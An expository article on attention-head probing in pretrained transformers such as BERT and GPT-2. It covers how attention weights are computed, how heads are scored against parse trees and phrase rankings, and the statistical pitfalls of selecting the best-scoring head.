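# What attention-head probing can and cannot show about the internal structure of pretrained language models

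## What is an attention head, and what does its attention matrix show?

Attention-head probing is a method for studying pretrained language models, which are neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. These models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads. For each piece of the text, a head computes how much to draw from every piece it can access. The results are numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights. A researcher who probes the heads compares these weights with an outside signal, which is information about the text from another source, such as a linguist's parse tree or a ranking of the text's phrases by importance, and reports the heads that match best.

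Researchers fairly often find heads whose attention weights closely match an outside signal. In *Rethinking Model Selection and Decoding for Keyphrase Generation with Pre-trained Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Wu, Ahmad and Chang (2023) found heads in several models whose weights rank the phrases of a scientific abstract much as a graph algorithm does. They concluded that these models implicitly compute which phrases are central. Even if the correlation is real, a head might score as well just by favouring long or frequent phrases, and the model's output might not depend on that head. The question is what we can conclude from such a match about the model's internal structure.

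### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. BERT became the standard model to study in this kind of work, and *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 papers about it. BERT also uses tokens that are not words, including a classification token at the start of every input and a separator token that marks where a stretch of text ends. Each of these has its own row and column in every attention matrix and can receive a great deal of attention.

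Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base size of BERT. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the model needs a separate signal for position. BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) presented T5, which instead adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

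The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention heads first bring in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running representation the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of their methods, describes a head as reading from the residual stream at some positions and writing to it at others.

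BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. The smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, has the same number, which makes the two easy to compare, as Kang and Shin did in *SAMRank* (2023). BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Papers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer. Some count from 0, so head 0-6 in Wu and colleagues' results is the seventh head of the first layer.

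### How a head computes its output

Each head has three learned matrices. It multiplies each token's current vector by each matrix to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value (64 numbers each in base BERT). Very loosely, the query represents the kind of information the token could use, the key represents what queries are matched against, and the value represents the content passed along if a query matches the key.

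To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A large result means a close match. The head divides each result by the square root of the key's length, because long vectors tend to produce large dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. Finally the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results. For all tokens at once, this comes to

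$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the query, key and value vectors, one row per token, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. The term *M* is a mask, which for the moment contains only zeros. The softmax part of the formula, everything before the final *V*, is the attention matrix.

In an invented example, the text is "Cats chase grey mice", each word is one token, and the head's keys have length 4. The four keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), and the query for "chase" is (2, 0, 1, 2). Its dot products with the keys are 4, 0, 2 and 4. Dividing these by √4 gives 2, 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 18.50. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.40, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0,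 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the head's output for "chase" is their weighted sum, (1.35, 0.20).

The layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end, multiplies them by one more learned matrix to bring them back to full length, and adds the result to the running representation of "chase".

### Rows, columns and the causal mask

Repeating the same procedure with the queries (1, 2, 0, 1) for "Cats", (0, 1, 1, 2) for "grey" and (0, 2, 2, 1) for "mice" gives the rest of the attention matrix. Each entry shows how much the token for its row attends to the token for its column.

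| | Cats | chase | grey | mice | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats** | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **chase** | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| **grey** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| **mice** | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| **Column sum** | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 4.00 |

The softmax makes every row sum to 1, but the columns need not. A column sum is the total attention a token receives from the whole text, including itself, and here "mice" receives nearly twice as much as "Cats". The column sums average 1 because each of the four rows distributes one unit of attention across four tokens, so one token can receive more only if others receive less. The matrix is also asymmetric, because the attention from "Cats" to "chase" is 0.53 and the attention from "chase" to "Cats" is 0.40. Anyone comparing a head with a relation between two words therefore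 has to choose a direction. Anyone who wants a single number per word, as both Kang and Shin and Wu and colleagues did when they looked for important phrases, can start from the column sums.

Many models restrict which tokens a head may draw on. Under a causal mask, a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The formula achieves this through *M*, which holds minus infinity wherever a token would attend to a later one; the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives those places no weight and divides the whole unit among the places that remain. With the same queries and keys as before, the matrix becomes:

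| | Cats | chase | grey | mice | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **chase** | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **grey** | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **mice** | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| **Column sum** | 2.09 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 4.00 |

The causal mask reverses the ranking by attention received, moving "cats" from last to first and "mice" from first to last, although no query or key has changed. The first token can receive attention from all four rows, including the full weight of 1 from its own row because it can attend only to itself, whereas the last token can receive attention only from its own row. In a model with a causal mask, a token's column sum therefore depends partly on its position, whatever the head has learned.

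Real matrices are too large to read this way, so researchers have to summarize them with some kind of score. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) fed BERT passages of up to 128 tokens. A 128-token passage gives 16,384 weights per head and more than 2.3 million across the model's 144 heads.

### Three families of models

The main structural difference between the model families that probing studies compare is whether they have a causal mask. The terms "encoder" and "decoder" come from the original transformer, which had one stack of layers (the encoder) to process the input and another (the decoder) to produce the output one token at a time.

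BERT is an encoder-only model with no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. It can't be trained simply by predicting each word from its context, because in a stack of several layers, information about a word could reach its own prediction through neighbouring tokens. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol, replaced 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. They didn't mask all of them because the mask symbol doesn't appear when the model is later used. They also trained BERT to tell whether the second of two passages followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

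GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, with a single stack and a causal mask in every layer. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word from all the previous ones (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The mask makes this task meaningful, because without it the model could copy the answer from the next position.

BART and T5 are encoder-decoder models. In each, the encoder reads a damaged text without a causal mask, and the decoder uses a causal mask and repairs the damage from left to right. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained BART's decoder to write out the whole original text. For their large model, they masked 30% of the tokens, replacing each missing stretch with a single mask symbol whatever its length, and shuffled the order of the sentences. T5's decoder writes only the missing parts. In an example from Raffel and colleagues, the sentence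 "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" loses "for inviting" and "last". Each gap gets its own marker, and the decoder produces the missing words along with the markers that show where they belong.

The decoder in such a model gets the encoder's output through cross-attention. Each decoder layer has a second set of heads, placed after the ones that attend within the decoder. Their queries come from the decoder's tokens, while their keys and values come from the encoder's final output. A cross-attention matrix therefore has a row for each decoder token and a column for each encoder token, and it need not be square. No causal mask applies to it, since the whole input is available from the start. An encoder-decoder model thus has attention matrices within the encoder, within the decoder, and between the two, so a result about "attention in BART" is hard to interpret without knowing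 which of these it concerns. Wu and colleagues used the attention within the decoder.

### Reading weights and training classifiers

Researchers have hoped to interpret models by reading these matrices since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that more interpretable models could be a side benefit of their design, and thought that many of the heads they plotted behaved in ways related to the syntax and meaning of the sentence. Earlier recurrent networks combined everything they had read into one hidden state, a list of numbers with no labels. An attention weight, by contrast, is labeled with the token that attends and the token attended to. Clark and colleagues argued that such a weight "has a clear meaning", namely how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. This correctly describes the formula, but it may not describe what information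 the model uses, because value vectors differ and later layers transform the result. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues already described the view that attention weights have a clear meaning as debated.

The main alternative remains the probing classifier, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher runs annotated text through the unchanged language model and collects the hidden states at some layer, which are the tokens' vectors. A second, usually small model then learns to predict the annotation from those vectors, for instance whether each word is a noun or a verb. If it does well on new text, the vectors contain information about parts of speech. The method is still widely used. For example, *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) relies on it to examine language models' representations.

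The weakness of this method is that the second model, the classifier, can learn things on its own. Belinkov describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave the classifier randomised labels that it could get right only by memorising them. Some classifiers, especially the more complex ones, scored well on the real labels and nearly as well on the random ones, so their accuracy may have come more from memorisation than from the language model's vectors.

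Scoring attention weights avoids this because there is no second model to train. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a ready-made classifier whose prediction for a given word is whichever other word gets the most weight. Belinkov calls such methods parameter-less, but picking the best of 144 heads by their scores is still a mild kind of fitting. A search for single heads can miss information that is spread over several heads, or that is in the hidden states but not in any attention matrix. Clark and colleagues also combined the two approaches by training a small classifier whose only inputs were the attention weights of all the heads, in both directions.

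The classifier and the head score both measure a correlation between something inside the model and a property of the text. Belinkov stresses that a model may not use the information that a classifier detects in it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the same point about attention weights in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They regard the weights as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by switching heads off.

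## How is a head scored against an outside signal?

Studies that score attention heads use different signals and different measures of agreement, but they follow much the same procedure:

1. Choose some texts and an outside signal for them.
2. Run the texts through the unchanged model and save every head's attention matrix for every text.
3. Merge the tokens of each word, so that the matrix has one row and one column per word, like the signal.
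4. Decide whether special tokens, such as BERT's separator, count.
5. Compute how well each head's matrix agrees with the signal, and combine the results over all texts.
6. Rank the heads and report the best.

The signal can come from people, from a program or from a model's output. Clark and colleagues took parse trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated by linguists. Wu and colleagues used MultipartiteRank (MPRank), an algorithm that gives each phrase of a document a centrality score, which measures the phrase's importance in a graph by its connections. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, had each model summarise each document ten times, at target lengths from 10 to 100 words, and calculated the share of summaries in which each word appeared. A word that appears even in the shortest summaries gets a high score. These scores come from the same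 model as the attention matrices, but they still count as an outside signal because they are not computed directly from the attention weights.

### From tokens to words

Parse trees and importance scores apply to whole words, but about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data consist of several tokens. Suppose "keyphrases" is split into "key" and "phrases", and the attention weights from "rank" to these tokens are 0.3 and 0.2. Clark and colleagues add them, so the weight from "rank" to the whole word is 0.5. If the weights from "key" and "phrases" to "rank" are 0.6 and 0.2, they take the mean, 0.4. Adding the weights to a split word and averaging the weights from it keeps each word's total outgoing attention at 1.

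In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) add the rows as well, so the attention from a two-token word totals 2. This doesn't affect a test that uses only the largest entry in each row, but it gives long words more influence on any score that compares entries from different rows. Zhou and colleagues average the attention that a word's tokens receive. Adding that attention favours words with many tokens, since each token attracts some attention of its own, while averaging penalises a word when the head concentrates on only one of its tokens. No option is neutral, and the choice can change the final score if the signal is related to word length.

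In some layers of BERT, over half of all attention goes to the separator token, so how special tokens are handled can affect a head's score. Clark and colleagues ignored the separator and classification tokens when they looked for the most-attended word, and report that this barely changed the accuracy of most heads. Scores based on the amount of attention a word receives are more sensitive to this choice. Suppose a head assigns 0.9 of a word's attention to the separator and 0.1 to "mice". Deleting the separator's column leaves a row that sums to 0.1, and rescaling that row to 1 raises the weight on "mice" from 0.1 to 1.

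### Signals that link two words

A dependency tree links every word except one, the root, to the word it grammatically depends on, which we call its parent. In "Cats chase grey mice", the root is "chase". "Cats" and "mice" depend on it as subject and object, and "grey" depends on "mice".

The most common test checks whether each word, ignoring its attention to itself, attends most to its parent. The invented head from the previous section, without its causal mask, gets two of three relations right, since "cats" gives its largest weight to "chase" and "grey" gives its largest to "mice" (0.53 each). It ties on the third, because "mice" gives 0.40 each to "chase", its parent, and "grey". Researchers usually compute a head's accuracy, its share of right answers, separately for each type of relation, since a head may do well on objects and badly on everything else.

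Clark and colleagues ran this test in both directions, from the dependent word to its parent and from the parent to the dependent. The second direction is harder because "chase" has two dependents and only one can get the most attention. Htut and colleagues ignored direction and accepted any link that joins the same two words as the tree does. By that rule, "mice" counts as correct however the tie is broken, since the tree also links it to "grey". The undirected rule is more lenient, so accuracies from the two studies are not directly comparable.

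The same test can be used for coreference, where two or more expressions refer to the same thing. For each later mention, such as "she", Clark and colleagues counted a success if its main word attended most to the main word of any earlier mention of the same person or thing. If the text has already mentioned someone five times, there are five correct answers, so the chance level varies from case to case.

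Since this test treats each word separately, the links it picks need not form a tree. Htut and colleagues also used the maximum spanning tree to test whether a single head could supply a whole parse. They treated the matrix as a graph with an arrow from every word to every other, weighted by attention. The maximum spanning tree is the set of arrows with the largest total weight among the sets that reach every word from the root by exactly one path.

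The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, the standard way to find this tree, first gives each word other than the root its strongest incoming arrow. In the example, "Cats" gets one from "chase" (0.40), "grey" gets one from "mice" (0.40) and "mice" gets one from "grey" (0.53). The last two form a loop that the root cannot reach, so the algorithm breaks it with the replacement that loses the least weight. Replacing the arrow into "mice" with the one from "chase" loses 0.53 − 0.40 = 0.13, while replacing the arrow into "grey" with the one from "chase" loses 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The algorithm therefore replaces the arrow into "mice", and the resulting tree has a total weight of 1.20 and matches the correct parse.

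The score for such a tree is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct links that it contains, ignoring their direction and type. Every matrix produces some tree, and a random tree over *n* words contains each correct link with probability 2/*n*. On average, a random tree therefore contains half the correct links in a four-word sentence and a tenth in a 20-word sentence. This makes the perfect score in the example less impressive than it looks. Htut and colleagues also gave the algorithm the correct root. They say this may have raised their results slightly, though equally for all the models they compared.

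### Signals that rank words or phrases

When the signal is one number per word or phrase, the head's attention must also be reduced to one number for each. Researchers usually take the attention each token receives (the column sum) and combine it over the tokens of the word or phrase. The method of combining varies, and Wu and colleagues' formula for phrases also multiplies by phrase length. Researchers then compare the head's list of numbers with the signal's. In the following invented example, two heads rank five phrases from a document.

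| Phrase | Centrality | Attention received, head A | Attention received, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| attention head | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| parse tree | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| corpus | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| sentence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Head A swaps the two most central phrases and head B swaps the two least central.

Spearman's rho compares ranks. If *d* is the difference between a phrase's two ranks and *n* is the number of phrases, then without ties

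$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For each head, two phrases are off by one rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

Kendall's tau counts how many pairs a head puts in the right order and how many in the wrong order. Five phrases make ten pairs, and each head gets nine right and one wrong, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data. In Wu and colleagues' results, the BERT-base head that agrees best with MPRank has a rho of 0.300 and a tau of 0.206, but the lower tau is not weaker evidence of agreement.

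Neither measure distinguishes between the two heads, although anyone looking for the document's main topic would prefer head B. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does, because it gives more weight to the top of the list. It divides the centrality of the phrase in position *i* by log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1) and adds up the results for the first *k* phrases in the head's order. It then divides this total by the total for the best possible order. With *k* = 3, head A's total is 0.6/1 + 1.0/1.58 + 0.3/2 = 1.38. The best possible total is 1.53, so head A scores 0.90, while head B has the top three in the right order and scores 1. nDCG@10 is the same calculation with *k* = 10.

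An nDCG value is easy to misread because its scale doesn't start at zero. A head that put the five phrases in exactly the reverse order would still get an nDCG@3 of 0.25, and random orders would average 0.61. Zhou and colleagues found that 505 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, reached an nDCG@10 of at least 0.5 on a set of chat dialogues. For the same model on news articles, a simple graph algorithm called TextRank had an nDCG@10 of 0.446, which could be read as moderate agreement, but its rho was −0.133, a slightly negative correlation over the whole list.

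This is a good reason to report both, as Zhou and colleagues do. They compared 14 measures and chose rho for the whole ranking and nDCG@10 for its top. Their best head on the dialogues has an nDCG@10 of 0.769 and a rho of only 0.352, so it is much better at finding a few important words than at ordering the rest. Some of the gap may come from ties. An importance score based on ten summaries can only take eleven values, and about half of the scored words have exactly 0.1. Tied words share an average rank, so the order in which the head ranks them cannot raise rho.

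Zhou and colleagues compute each score within a document and average the results across documents. If the phrases of all documents are pooled into one list instead, differences between documents can produce a correlation. For example, if short documents have both higher centrality scores and higher attention totals, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the head ranks the phrases within each document at random.

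### Scores on artificial text

Some researchers avoid annotation by writing texts for which they know in advance where a particular kind of head should attend. The best-known example is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked to models' ability to learn from their context. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes B more likely as the next token.

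To test for the attention part, a researcher generates a sequence of random tokens, repeats it, and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. In the sequence "fork moon seven fork moon seven", the second "fork" should attend to the first "moon". A head that always put all its attention on the correct token would score 1. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to "moon" just because it is a plausible next word, without matching the second "fork" to the first. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives a similar reason, which is to keep normal word statistics out of the measurement.

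The correct answer here is certain, unlike a parser's output, but papers still define the score differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measures attention to the token after the earlier copy. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the name "prefix matching score" for attention to the earlier copy, from the second "fork" to the first. An ideal induction head would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

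*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) extends the method to concepts that span several tokens, and measures attention to the last token of the concept as well as to the next token in a random sequence. It also weights attention by the value vectors, so that attention to an unimportant start token counts for less. Olsson and colleagues, who left the start token out of the input by mistake in one of their tests, warn that doing so would give anomalously low scores to some heads that match prefixes on real text.

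### The luck of the best head

Step 6 of the procedure always produces a top-ranked head, even if no head has anything to do with the signal. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) gave the labels "previous token head" and "induction head" to unlabeled GPT-2 heads that ranked in the top ten on the relevant score, a criterion that some heads in any model would meet. They also recomputed the scores for heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same token, and replaced one of the three that *Interpretability in the Wild* had named because another head scored higher.

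The less data there is, the higher the best head can score by luck. If a head's ranking of *n* phrases is unrelated to the signal, rho averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is about 0.23 for 20 phrases. The highest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. So on a single document with 20 phrases, the best of 144 uninformative heads will have a rho of about 0.6. Averaging rho over several documents divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of documents.

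| Documents | Standard deviation of one head's average rho | Expected rho of the best of 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The number of heads matters much less. With 1,000 heads instead of 144, the top head would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.6. Real heads also aren't independent. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often behave alike, which reduces the number of separate chances for a high score by luck.

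The calculation assumes that an uninformative head errs in a different direction on each document. A head that always favours early phrases errs in the same direction every time. If central phrases also tend to come early, this head will have a positive rho on nearly every document, and averaging over a thousand of them only makes the estimate more precise. The main threat therefore shifts from chance to systematic bias as the sample grows. Wu and colleagues report only the best head of each model, chosen on the same test papers used to score it. With thousands of papers, this barely affects the size of the correlation. The choice of head is less secure, since in BERT-large head 0-5 has the highest rho and head 0-6 the highest tau. More data of the same kind won't show whether position, length or repetition produces the correlation.

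A large test set can also contain very few examples of a particular relation. Htut and colleagues report the accuracy of the best of 384 heads for each of 15 grammatical relations. One of these is the clausal subject, as in "What she said surprised them". All seven accuracies they give for it are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably contains just 27 examples of it. The best head in a BERT with random weights reached 22.2% on this relation, that network's highest score on any relation, but this is only six correct answers out of 27. Ordinary BERT scored 48.1% and a version with further training on logical inference scored 63.0%, a difference of about four examples. Htut and colleagues cite this gap as a sign that such training helps with long-distance relations. Accuracy also rises on a second relation, adverbial clauses, but the clausal-subject result adds little evidence.

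### Held-out texts and corrected tests

The simplest protection against luck is to choose the head on one set of texts and measure it on another. A head that reached 0.6 by chance on the first set will average 0 on the second. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine pieces of evidence, selects the heads that give most of the attention to the relevant letters in some blocks of conversation and measures them in others. If both sets come from the same source, though, they share its biases, so a head that attends more to early phrases will score as well on new scientific abstracts as on the old ones.

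Another approach is to test each head for significance and correct for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability that an uninformative head would score at least as high as the one observed. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about seven of 144 uninformative heads will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is above 99.9% if they are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass.

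*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" activity, because they had deliberately left out such a correction. The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are random. Some of the many quantities computed from its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with the sentences' sentiment at p < 0.05. A correction would probably remove these correlations. According to the paper, this is the easy case, and results that clearly beat chance but do not beat a random network are harder to deal with.

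It also describes a test that suits head selection well. Run the whole analysis on the real model, then on *B* null versions that lack the relation in question, for example with the signal's values shuffled. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null results at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

When the analysis selects the best-scoring of 144 heads, each null run must repeat that selection by scoring all 144 heads and keeping the highest score. The real highest score is then compared with the highest scores from the null runs, so no separate correction for the number of heads is needed.

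The smallest p-value such a test can give is 1/(*B* + 1), which may be too large to pass a correction for multiple tests. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected sets of heads in a model for images and text with 20 random sets from the same layers, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The study covers 12 settings, and the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, requires the smallest of the 12 p-values to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The paper acknowledges that no result could have passed. Passing would have required at least 239 random sets.

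Earlier studies assigned roles to heads by various rules of thumb. For example, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) counts a head as positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In *The heads hypothesis* (2021), Pande, Budhraja and colleagues built a formal test that scores every role the same way. For each token, they list the tokens to which a head with a given role should attend, and call this list the sieve. For a local head, the sieve contains the tokens up to two places away, and for a syntactic head, the grammatically related ones. The score is the average weight on tokens in the sieve divided by the average weight on all tokens. In a 20-token text, the average weight is 0.05, so a head that puts a total weight of 0.4 on a two-token sieve averages 0.2 there and scores 4. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

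They computed the score on 1,000 texts for each of four tasks, using versions of BERT fine-tuned on those tasks. They assigned a head a role only if a one-tailed test showed that its mean score was above 3 (p < 0.05). They found that a few texts with extreme scores could raise a head's average above 3 even when the test didn't support the role.

They tested each head for each role separately and describe no correction for the number of tests. This probably does little harm here, since only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. But with 1,000 texts, nearly any head will be clearly above or below the threshold of 3, so the choice of threshold largely determines which heads pass. They chose 3 because it is the first whole number above the average score in their data, about 2.8, and acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. Passing the test for one role also doesn't rule out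 another explanation. On average, 71% of the heads that passed as syntactic also passed as local, because grammatically related words tend to be close together.

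## Do single heads follow grammar and other known relations?

A head that always attends to the next word gets many grammatical relations right. Clark and colleagues therefore compared BERT's heads with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at a set distance. For direct objects, the best such rule picks the word two places to the left of the object. This correctly links "mice" to its verb in "chase grey mice", but in "chase mice" it picks the word before the verb. They chose the best distance separately for each relation, so a head beats the baseline only if it is more accurate than every fixed distance.

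The table covers some of the relations in the Wall Street Journal text and gives the most accurate of BERT-base's 144 heads for each. The examples run from the dependent word to its parent, and all scores are percentages.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-offset baseline | Minimum accuracy where the baseline fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | "up" → "give" | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90 |
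| Determiner | "the" → "cat" | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | "mice" → "chase" | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" → "chased" | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Object of a preposition | "garden" → "in" | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 64 |
| Adjective | "grey" → "mice" | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Noun in a compound | "parse" → "tree" | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |
| Subject | "cats" → "chase" | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
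| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 11 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For determiners, the rule "pick the next word" is right 51.7% of the time, and head 8-11 is right 94.3% of the time. Even if the head gets every case right where the rule works, the other 42.6 points must come from the 48.3% of cases where the rule fails, so it must be right in at least 88% of those. This minimum is more informative than the difference between head and baseline, which is limited by how high the baseline already is. The particle head, for example, beats its baseline by less than eight points but could not have beaten it by much more.

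So no fixed distance can explain the results for particles, determiners and objects. Another fairly shallow rule still might. For example, a head that attends to the next noun, however far away, would do very well on determiners. The results for compounds give no evidence of anything beyond distance, and those for subjects, which one might expect to matter most, are rather weak. The published table is also a favourable selection, since it contains the ten most common relations and five more on which some head does well. Clark and colleagues say that on many relations the heads only slightly improve on the baseline.

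The coreference test used annotated documents cut to 128 tokens. Head 5-4 attended most to a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases. Choosing the nearest other mention is correct in 27% of cases, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word is correct in 52%. A small rule-based system that also checks number and gender reaches 69%. The head beats word matching by 17 points for pronouns and 18 for phrases built on common nouns, but only 6 for names, so it does more than find repeated words.

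### Specialists and whole sentences

Htut and colleagues repeated the test on BERT-large and on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text. They used sentences from the English part of Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD), a treebank with the same 1,000 sentences in many languages. The best BERT-large head reached 86.4% for objects, against 40.5% for always choosing the most common position. The figures were 60.7% against 40.4% for subjects, and 84.0% against 78.7% for adjectives. These results are similar to the earlier ones, despite the bigger model, different text and more lenient scoring.

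They then built a complete tree from each head's matrix. The best trees usually beat a right-branching tree, which chains each word to the next, but not by much, even though they supplied the correct root only for the heads' trees. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences. They added that reading attention weights directly may not reveal much of what BERT knows about syntax.

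Clark and colleagues, however, wrote that BERT's attention maps contain a fairly thorough representation of English syntax. The results behind the two conclusions agree, even though the conclusions sound opposed, because a head can be perfect on one relation and still score low overall. If one link in 20 is a direct object, a head that gets all of these right and a tenth of the other links right has an overall accuracy of 14.5%. Clark and colleagues didn't find a single head that captures syntax as a whole either. Their best head overall scored 34.5%, only eight points above a baseline that links the words in a chain. Their more optimistic conclusion is based on combining heads.

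For this they used their small classifier over the weights of all 144 heads, in which the probability that word *i* is the parent of word *j* is

$$p(i\mid j)\propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

where α<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from *i* to *j* in head *k*. Training sets only the 288 numbers *w* and *u*, which determine how much each head counts in each direction. A larger version lets these numbers depend on the two words, so that the determiner head can count for more when one of the words is "the". It represents the words by GloVe vectors, ready-made lists of numbers that reflect which words occur together.

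They measured the result by the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which the parser picks the right parent. Unlike UUAS, UAS counts a link as correct only if its direction is right.

| Input to the parser | UAS |
|---|---|
| None (right-branching chain) | 26 |
| Attention of a mostly random BERT, with word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and distances, without attention | 58 |
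| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention with word vectors | 77 |

The random network shows how much the classifier can learn by itself. It scores 30, because the word vectors in this design can only change the weight of each head, which leaves the classifier little to work with if the attention is uninformative. The 19 points between 58 and 77 are probably the fairest measure of what BERT's attention contributes. The classifier that uses attention alone beats the one that uses words and distances by just three points, but it isn't given the words.

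Heads can be combined with much less training. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, used annotated sentences only to choose which heads to average. The best tree from a single BERT head had a UAS of 37.2, against 35.5 for a chain. Averaging up to four heads for each relation and direction, then merging the results into one tree, raised the UAS to 52.0. Combining heads helps partly because a single head often covers only part of a relation. For example, one head finds an adjective's noun when it is up to two words away, while another finds it at longer distances.

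That version used 48 different heads. A simpler version used the same four heads for every relation in each direction, eight in total, and scored 51.2. Matching heads to relations therefore added less than a point, and nearly all of the gain came from averaging. This gives some reason to doubt that each relation has its own specialized head and that a parse combines the output of those heads, since a few heads that are each moderately good at many relations do almost as well.

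### Whose tree?

The parse tree used to score a head reflects a theory of grammar. Linguists disagree about which of two words depends on the other, and treebanks settle such questions by convention. The raw text a model learns from isn't labeled with these conventions, so a low score may only mean that the head follows a different one.

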